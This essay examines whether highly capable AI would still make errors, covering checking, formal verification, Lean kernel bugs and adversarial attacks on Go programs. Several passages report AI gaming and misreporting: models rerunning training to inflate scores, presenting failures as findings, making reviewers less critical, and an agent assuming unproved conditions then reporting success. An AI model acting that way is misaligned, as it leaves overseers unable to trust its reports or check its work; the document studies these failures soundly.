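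Irving's AI would have an advantage over people who buy models from competing companies, because it designs its own checkers and could make them differ on purpose. Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two had started out making different mistakes. But they say that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is a difficult open problem. A self-designing AI would have to solve that problem before it could rely on its copies to catch each other's misunderstandings.

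### Whether errors are easier to recognise than to avoid

An agent doesn't need a vote if it can recognise errors. A single copy that spots the hole in a login system can overrule twenty that missed it. Irving expects that checking a thought will often take less work than producing it, and his reason is that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A large sudoku may take a very long time to fill in, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. If P ≠ NP, some problems are harder to solve than to check. Irving treats P ≠ NP as a fact, and most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

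Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking a design is always easier than producing it. If an attacker breaks into a login system, it is easy to confirm that the system has a hole. To confirm that it has none, a checker must rule out every possible attack, and P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect that to be easier than writing the system. The designer may be able to supply a proof of security that a computer can check, but many designs come without one. Irving claims only that error correction works where errors are easier to recognise, and the false physics arguments he later described to 80,000 Hours show that sometimes they are not.

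AI models also judge some work more favourably than they should. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge that has the same misunderstanding as the model it is marking will take the error for the right answer.

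Newer models have similar trouble with their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Such an agent would gain little from a second attempt, because it might reject the better version.

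*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would have seemed to confirm the finding. Simpler work can go better. Epoch already leaves part of the job of making basic charts to AI, and Hong and colleagues dropped that task after an earlier round of tests in October because Claude Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably on the first try most of the time.

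A separate copy of a model can be a better critic than the copy that did the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A reviewing copy usually gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work, especially if told not to trust the first copy's own description. On harder tasks, a persuasive write-up could convince the reviewer that the first copy had done things it hadn't. Reviewers often missed cheating unless told what kind to look for, and when the first copy chose its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made them less critical. These models are no longer the newest, and the researcher thought it about 70% likely that such problems would greatly diminish within a year, but was more pessimistic about work that even experts find hard to check.

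In some of the failures, the model could recognise its error when prompted. If the researcher asked whether it had followed all of its instructions, it would typically answer at once that it had not. Irving sees the same pattern in society, where he blames the most serious errors on poor communication between those who have found the error and those who could act on it. He gives climate change as an example.

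Repetition can even create errors if an agent wants to look successful. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better way of training a model. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method could look good by luck. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the records show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. If a worthless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above the average by luck alone. An honest agent could have averaged the same ten runs and found that the method was worthless.

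These results are weaker evidence against Irving's argument than they appear. He predicts that an AI will make no errors "whenever it desired", and agents that know their results are misleading have the ability to avoid the error but not the desire. The limit that GPT-6 Astra set too low is stronger evidence against him, because nothing suggests that the model knew about the mistake.

### Knowing that one can err

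An agent has to suspect an error before it will look for one. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argues that a superintelligent AI would always have reason to suspect one. The paper responds to stories in which an AI told to make people happy decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and ignores their protests. Loosemore says such an AI would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". But he argues that a superintelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to stop a search early for lack of resources. It could not know all this and still dismiss overwhelming evidence that its plan was a mistake. He adds that an AI that often ignored such evidence could hardly have become superintelligent.

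One commenter objected that the AI might not have made a mistake by its own standards. If its programmers gave it a faulty definition of benevolence, it could know that they had meant something else and still pursue the faulty definition. Their protests would then be evidence of what people want, but not evidence that the plan fails to meet the AI's goal.

Even an AI that cares what people meant can't avoid a particular mistake just by knowing that it makes mistakes. If it foresaw the mistake, it would change the plan, so the mistakes that do harm are mostly the ones it didn't foresee. Early aircraft designers knew that aircraft crash, and some of the designs they felt sure of crashed anyway. The AI must also use the same fallible reasoning to decide when it has checked enough and whether to ask for advice.

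Loosemore prefers a design in which many weak constraints settle each decision together, as he believes they do in the human brain. No single faulty constraint could then commit the AI to a disastrous plan. This design resembles von Neumann's bundle of wires and has the same weakness. It protects the AI against scattered faults, but not against a misunderstanding that pushes most of the constraints in the same direction.

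Still, an agent can benefit from knowing roughly how often it errs, even if it doesn't know which plans are wrong. Suppose experience shows that 1% of its plans contain a serious error, and that a $1,000 check would catch half of these. On average, the check prevents one serious error in every 200 plans, so it is worth paying for whenever such an error would cost more than $200,000. But this calculation requires the 1% estimate to be about right, and the estimate is based on errors that were eventually discovered. It leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, and a new kind of problem may produce far more of them.

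## Proving a design correct, and the errors that proof leaves

Voting and checking make errors rarer. For some kinds of error, an engineer can instead choose tools that make the error impossible, even if the programmer is tired or the agent is careless.

### Errors that a language rules out

A program written in C reserves a block of memory, uses it and then releases it. If the program reads the block again by mistake, it may read data that another part of the program has since stored there, such as a customer's password. C also lets a program write past the end of a block and overwrite whatever comes next. Attackers have exploited these memory errors for decades, and programmers who know them well still make them.

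The language Rust prevents most of them with rules about ownership. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the program releases the memory when the owner no longer needs it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, rejects any code in which a borrower might use the data after its release, or in which one part might change the data while another is reading it. The compiler can't always determine whether a program will read past the end of a list, so Rust checks for that while the program runs and stops the program if it happens. A shop can restart its login system after such a stop, but stopping isn't always safe. Ariane 5's guidance computers detected the oversized number and shut down, and the rocket lost control.

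Google has been moving Android's new code to Rust and other memory-safe languages. Google counted 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and The Hacker News (2025) puts the 2024 count at fewer than 50. These flaws fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google (2025) reports that their share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

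According to The Hacker News, Google also finds a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. This may overstate Rust's advantage, because people have had longer to search the older code. Still, no change of model or instructions in the tests of AI-written code produced anything close to a thousandfold improvement. Rust code still has some memory-safety flaws, partly because programmers can switch off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", for example to control hardware directly.

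If Google's counts and percentages cover the same set of flaws, Android's vulnerabilities other than memory errors rose from about 70 in 2019 to as many as 160 in 2024. Rust may not have caused the rise, since Android grew and researchers who could no longer find memory errors may have looked for other flaws. But a compiler that rules out one class of error doesn't prevent the rest, and Rust will compile a login system that allows unlimited guesses.

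### What a proof consists of

A general-purpose programming language can rule out only what is wrong in every program. Allowing unlimited guesses is a flaw in a login system but harmless in a word game. To rule it out, an engineer has to say what her particular program should do. She writes a specification in a formal language and adopts a model of the machine that defines what each instruction does. She then needs a proof that every possible run of the program on that model meets the specification, including runs on inputs that nobody has tested.

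A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from a few fixed rules. Checking a proof does not take great skill, even when finding it does, so the engineer can accept one from an author she has no reason to trust.

Proving most software correct used to take too much work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) cites eleven person-years for verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Verifying CompCert, a compiler for C, took more than three times as much code as the compiler itself.

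A correct proof can also certify a wrong design. Suppose the shop wants a routine that sorts a list of prices, and the engineer specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

$$\text{out}_i \le \text{out}_{i+1}\quad\text{for every } i$$

A sorting routine that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only that the output be in order, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof that it meets the specification is valid, and a proof checker accepts it. If the engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, a routine can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. She also has to require that every number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Even then, she has put no limit on how long the routine may take.

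The proof did not reveal the omission because leaving out a requirement makes a specification easier to meet, while requiring too much makes it harder. If the engineer had required each price to be strictly greater than the one before, no routine could have sorted a list with two equal prices, and the failed proof would have revealed the mistake.

A proof can also rely on a wrong model of the machine. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley published a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, with an argument that it was correct. The search finds the middle of that part by adding the positions of its two ends and dividing by two. This always works with mathematical whole numbers, but in Java an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum becomes negative. Joshua Bloch, who had used the same method in Java's standard library,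 reported in 2006 that it failed on lists of about a billion items or more. The error had gone unnoticed in the library for roughly nine years.

### Errors that testers found in verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and checked whether the outputs differed. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly.

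The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert, but outside what the proof covers. Some were in an unverified part that reads the C code before the verified part runs. Others arose because the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's middle stages of translation, where all the other compilers had errors. CompCert does less to speed up the code than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for errors, but the result is still among the best evidence that proof removes the errors it covers.

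Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for what is left. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate to keep a service running when one of them fails. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
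| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the tools reported success when the prover it relied on had crashed. Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof, such as how large a message the network could carry. A more careful proof of the same theorem would not have prevented these bugs, but ordinary tests of the connecting code could have exposed many of them.

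### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs now take much less time to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. That proof and most other recent ones use Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians.

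On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

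A proof checker would have caught a wrong sign, because the next step would not have followed. However, one error has been found in roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code and none so far in 325 with it, which is too little evidence to show how much the code helped. Xena also finds that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

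Xena also gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that no natural numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Anyone trying to prove this version would fail and discover the mistake.

Some statements are far too long to check by eye. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the rarest groups, and describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That inference is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It would be weak for the sorting routine, because the faulty specification was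 easier to prove than the correct one.

A formal proof may also follow a different argument from the text it accompanies. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A checked proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean regardless of the written argument, so mathematicians can accept the Lean proof without having verified the written one. Engineers have more reason to worry about such a mismatch, because customers run the program itself, not a formal version of it.

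### Errors in the proof checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproven claim about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted it because of a bug. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel did not check one part of certain definitions, so a proof could contain nonsense there without being rejected. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker by another programmer. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let through the particular form of nonsense the disproof contained.

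That week, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He added that Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, has had such bugs too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but the Collatz case shows that someone who searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept may find one.

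Lean's developers have since applied proof to the checker itself. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof eliminates programming mistakes in the checker, but it assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows the risk of relying on code outside the kernel's logic. A bug in how Lean split text made an absurdly short "proof" appear to pass, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. Breitner has used AI to produce a Rust version of con-leche because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers.

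These checkers are now reliable enough for very important work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

### Verified software written by AI

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including encryption, secure network connections and a messaging program. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, worked in SPARK, a language designed for proof. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions the software had to meet. One encryption method took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable.

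Most of these conditions required only that the program not fail while running, for example by reading past the end of a list. The agents proved that some of the simpler encryption routines compute the right result, but not that the network connections as a whole work correctly. One defect was in a routine that always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the encryption method but wrong for the larger ones. The smallest version passed the official tests, so only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

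Another agent error was in an implementation of SSH, a standard way to log in to a distant computer. The standard requires each side to compute its keys from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded because none of the conditions being proved covered the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, also worked, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had written the programs at both ends, both would probably have contained the same swap and exchanged messages successfully.

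The agent also weakened the proof when it got stuck. In an early module, it told the prover to assume conditions it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded many sections of code from checking. He could not ban exclusions outright because some code, such as that handling network connections, needs them.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on the specification. They gave 500 real problems from open-source software to Claude Opus 4.8, with varying amounts of help, and checked its repairs with tests it had not seen. For the runs that used a verifier, the table shows the average over three verifiers.

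| What the agent had to work with | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| The description of the problem | 85.0% |
| The description, a verifier and a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
| The description and the location of the repair | 88.2% |
| The description, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The tests were too lenient. When Ma and colleagues searched for inputs on which a repair behaved differently from the known correct one, the first figure fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. With a correct specification, 94.2% of repairs passed both the tests and the verifier. But an AI agent had written these specifications after seeing the correct repair. The gain therefore shows how much a specification helps when its writer already knows the answer, and the designer of something new can't expect that much help.

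When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications without that help, only 56% passed an audit by other AI models. Within the functions they covered, these specifications rarely let a faulty program through. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out whole functions that the repair also needed to change. The engineer made the same kind of mistake when she specified the order of the prices but forgot the prices themselves. Better models may leave out less, but the prover will not flag anything they do leave out.

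### What proof removes and what it moves

Applied to the shop's login system, proof affects each source of error differently:

| Source of error | Effect of proof |
|---|---|
| A known solution not applied | Removes the error if the specification requires the solution, such as a limit on failed logins |
| A missing fact | Moves it into the assumptions, such as how the supplier's software checks dates |
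| Random variation | Removes it from the code, because the checker rejects every faulty attempt, but not from the specification |
| A wrong specification | Leaves it in place |
| A problem too hard to compute | Covers every sequence of requests without trying each one, if somebody can find a proof |
| Chance | Leaves it in place, unless the model of the machine includes hardware faults |
| An opponent | Removes attacks that the model covers, but not others, such as guessing a secret from how long the program takes to answer |

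Suppose the login system takes 10,000 decisions in the code and 100 in the specification and assumptions, and the agent gets each one wrong once in a thousand times. By the compounding formula, the chance that everything is right is about one in 24,000. Proof rules out errors in the 10,000 code decisions, which raises the chance to about 90%. This estimate assumes that specifications are no harder to get right than code. For current agents they seem to be harder, since 44% of Claude Opus 4.8's specifications failed the audit on repairs that changed an average of only 14 lines.

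## Sources of error that remain at any level of intelligence

An agent more intelligent than Claude Opus 4.8 would probably write better specifications. It is less clear that intelligence would protect it from errors caused by taking on harder tasks, the effort of checking, events nobody can predict, or opponents who look for mistakes.

### Harder tasks

In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, juggins describes an "incompetence gap" between what an agent attempts and what it can do reliably. More intelligence makes today's hard tasks easy, but the gap remains if the agent then attempts harder ones.

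Suppose an agent fails at one in ten of the hardest tasks it accepts and at one in a million of the tasks it has mastered. If 1% of its work is hard, then in 10,000 tasks it should expect ten failures on the hundred hard tasks and about 0.01 on all the others. Making the agent more intelligent changes which tasks count as hard, but it should still expect ten failures if 1% of its work is at the new limit of its ability. Similarly, in the chess study, the danger of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating did.

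But the agent doesn't have to keep working at its limit. One of juggins's commenters agreed that there is always a harder problem but doubted that the harder ones matter. The universe may be endlessly complex, but an AI might need to handle very little of that complexity to achieve its goals, including ones that would be disastrous for people.

An agent could also decline risky tasks. If it turned down all hundred hard tasks, it would expect only 0.01 failures on the rest. juggins accepts that an AI might become reluctant to do some of what people ask if it knew that actions it didn't understand could destroy it. Another commenter argued that, because the universe might last a trillion years, a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by spending a thousand years planning how to build a more intelligent successor safely before doing so.

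To decline the right tasks, an agent has to know which ones are beyond it. Suppose it mistakes five of the hundred hard tasks for familiar ones and declines the other 95. It would expect 0.5 failures on those five, about fifty times as many as on all the tasks it has mastered. The real number would probably be higher, because an agent is most likely to misjudge the tasks it understands least. Even the most accurate agent on Princeton's list could barely tell its successes from its failures. A more intelligent agent should do better, but it will have the least experience to judge from when a task is new.

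Competition also makes it harder to decline a task. juggins expects AI companies to release systems that are impressive but also "screw a lot of things up", because customers will use them anyway. Suppose ten companies' agents consider a task that is too dangerous for any of them, and each independently has a 95% chance of declining it. The chance that at least one accepts is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The superintelligence that waits a thousand years avoids it only if it has no rivals. Declining can also do harm. An agent that refuses to design a vaccine during an epidemic makes no design errors, but more people die of the disease.

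More intelligence reduces this source of error only if the agent is free to choose its tasks and the added intelligence helps it choose them better.

### Errors worth tolerating

Even if an AI could avoid almost any error it wanted to, as Irving expects, it might not always want to pay for that. Suppose that reducing the chance of failure on a decision to p costs k ln(1/p), which is roughly what happens if each round of checking catches the same share of the remaining errors. If a failure costs L, the total expected cost of the decision is

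$$C(p)=k\ln\frac{1}{p}+pL$$

Suppose reducing the error rate to p costs k ln(1/p) in checking, and an error loses L. The checking cost plus the expected loss is lowest when p = k/L. If k is $1,000 and L is $10 million, the best error rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent spends about $9,200 on checking and accepts an expected loss of $1,000. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 100,000 would cost another $2,300 and save only $900.

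The numbers are invented, and real checking costs may not follow this formula. If they do, no budget is large enough to bring the error rate to zero, but extra reliability is cheap. If a failure would cost $10 billion instead of $10 million, the best error rate falls to 1 in 10 million, and the agent spends about $16,100 on checking. It is a thousand times less likely to fail for less than twice the price. This supports Irving's view that an agent would make very few errors on important decisions.

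A more intelligent agent can probably check its work more cheaply. If checking becomes ten times cheaper, k is $100 and the best error rate falls tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. But people would probably give such an agent more to do. Suppose engineers used to make 10,000 of these decisions a year, with one failure on average. If the agent makes a million a year, it will average ten failures, even though each decision is safer. The number of failures depends on how much the work grows. If the agent made only five times as many decisions as the engineers, failures would halve.

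The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the checking bears the whole loss. Suppose a break-in at the online shop would cost its customers and others $10 million, but the company that built the login system would lose only $100,000. The best error rate for the company is then 1 in 100. A more intelligent agent working only for the company's profit would not fix this, and might find cheaper ways to leave the customers at risk.

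Sometimes an agent can't lower its error rate, however much it spends on checking. If every check has the same blind spot, further checks catch nothing. And if a failure would kill everyone, L is so large that the agent would have to check almost endlessly to satisfy the formula, so it may do better not to make the attempt.

### Limits of prediction and computation

Some failures happen by chance. In standard quantum mechanics, nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, and a particle from that decay can flip a bit in a computer's memory. No agent, however intelligent, can guarantee that this will never happen to the shop's server.

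Engineers can design for random hardware faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, so it can repair any single flipped bit in the block. Suppose a block has 72 bits, each with a one in a billion chance of flipping on a given day, and the memory repairs itself daily. The chance that one bit in the block flips is about 7 in 100 million, but the chance that two flip on the same day, which the memory can't repair, is about 3 in a quadrillion. Random faults make perfect reliability impossible, but error rates can still be extremely low as long as the faults are independent.

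In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast is then useful for about ten days. An agent that measures the weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast for about twenty days, and one that measures it a million times more accurately can forecast for about thirty. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that better measurements and calculations extend reliable predictions only "for a bit longer". Heat and quantum effects also add tiny uncertainties that no agent can remove, however intelligent, and the system becomes unpredictable once these grow large enough to matter.

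One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong objected that limits on prediction have little to do with how far AI can surpass people. The reader agrees that superintelligence is not omniscience but thinks there is "ample headroom above humans", and imagines an AI that can do everything ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do. Such an AI couldn't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, which no person can do either, but it could still be a far better engineer than any person.

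Design errors depend even less on prediction than this exchange suggests, because a designer can often avoid the need to predict. An engineer doesn't know when the worst storm of the century will hit her bridge, but she can build the bridge to survive a worse one. A pendulum hanging from another pendulum can swing chaotically, so a clockmaker uses a single pendulum.

This doesn't help when the task is to make the prediction itself. If the shop asks how many umbrellas it will sell in the second week of next October, the agent can recommend ordering extra, but it can't avoid being wrong about the number. An agent designing its own successor has a similar problem. One of juggins's commenters expects mistakes to almost disappear but makes an exception for designing more intelligent agents, because simulating one would amount to building it. The designer could still try to prove that its successor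 has a particular property.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. These results also apply to a superintelligent agent running on a computer, so it can't have a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether the program meets its specification.

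Other problems can be solved but may take too long. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through a list of towns. With one exact method, the work roughly doubles with each extra town, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time. If P ≠ NP, no method is both exact and fast on every list.

However, these results concern methods that must work in every case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Some fast methods guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. A delivery company can usually accept a slightly longer route.

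Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to analyse. Nobody can write a program that determines, for every program, whether it stops. But if an engineer writes a login system in which each loop runs at most a fixed number of times, it is easy to prove that the system stops. A more intelligent agent could handle more complicated designs, but it might make fewer errors if it still chose simple ones.

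### Opponents

An opponent looks for a design's weakest point instead of running into it by chance. If a login system fails on one input in a trillion, honest customers may never enter that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Go is a good test of whether great ability protects an agent from opponents. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs have been stronger than any human for years. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

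According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, an attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save them but keeps rating its position as good until it is too late. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues found that the attack could still work when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

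KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this and two other defences. In one, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. None of the defences held:

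| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some form of the original trick. Another attacker used a different trick and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version. In this trick, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. Its trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

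Some defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. The defender also lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

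In a discussion of *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer offered an explanation for the program's flaws. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and groups of stones that form a closed ring are rare in those games. These groups come in an enormous number of variants, differing in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and how close each group is to capture. KataGo's skill in ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to them, so it has many separate flaws. An attacker who finds one or two has no reason to look for more, so the others remain for the next attacker.

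More recent work has not settled whether the weakness can be removed. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and reduced the original attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games. They did not measure it against an attacker trained to beat the new network, which is the test the other defences failed. KataGo switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. The project reports that they are stronger and more efficient than its older networks, but its announcements do not mention the ring attack.

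The professional Go player Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, believes the weakness remains. Ifeng's *Eight-time Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI* (2026) reports that he said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately confused moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is weak evidence about the newest networks, because the article is second-hand and doesn't name the version he meant.

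People can also beat KataGo by playing well if they start with an advantage. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, won a series against it in July. According to the Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. After losing the first game, he chose an opening that left less of the board to fight over. His win isn't evidence of a hidden flaw like the one the ring attack exploits.

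The Go attacks are strong evidence that an agent can be far better than people on average and still make errors that amateurs would avoid. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because KataGo doesn't learn from a loss until somebody retrains it. A person who loses to the ring attack can work out what went wrong and avoid it in the next game, and a more general agent might do the same. Errors caused by opponents are also avoidable in principle in Go, because the game is finite and a program that knew the result of every position would never lose a won game.

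Outside games, attackers can become more intelligent too. Suppose a login system has 20 holes. The designer's agent looks for them and repairs what it finds, then an equally capable attacker looks for what is left. If each finds any given hole with probability q, independently, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the designer missed is

$$1-\big(1-q(1-q)\big)^{20}$$

In a simple example, a design has 20 holes, the designer searches first and repairs the ones it finds, and an attacker then looks for any that remain. If each side independently has a 50% chance of finding any given hole, the attacker almost always succeeds. When that chance is 90%, the attacker succeeds 85% of the time, and when it is 99%, only 18% of the time. Greater intelligence on both sides therefore eventually favours the designer, who searches first. If both use the same model and tend to miss the same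 holes, the designer does even better. But this example assumes that the holes are few and that a repair doesn't create new ones. With 20,000 holes, the attacker would almost certainly succeed even when the chance is 99%. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo has so many variants that KataGo may be closer to the case with 20,000 holes.

### Deutsch's view that problems are inevitable

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Any explanation may turn out to be wrong, and solving one problem leads to new ones. But Deutsch thinks people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, if they know how. juggins could cite his claim that problems are inevitable, and Irving could cite his claim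 that they are soluble.

Neither half of Deutsch's view implies a particular error rate, because the view is compatible with both of the following agents. One makes a serious error every ten years on average, forever. The other makes an average of 1/n serious errors in its nth year. The second agent's expected total grows without limit, so it should always expect more errors, but they become rarer. It should expect about 5.2 in its first century, 0.7 in its second and less than 0.1 in the century after its thousandth year.

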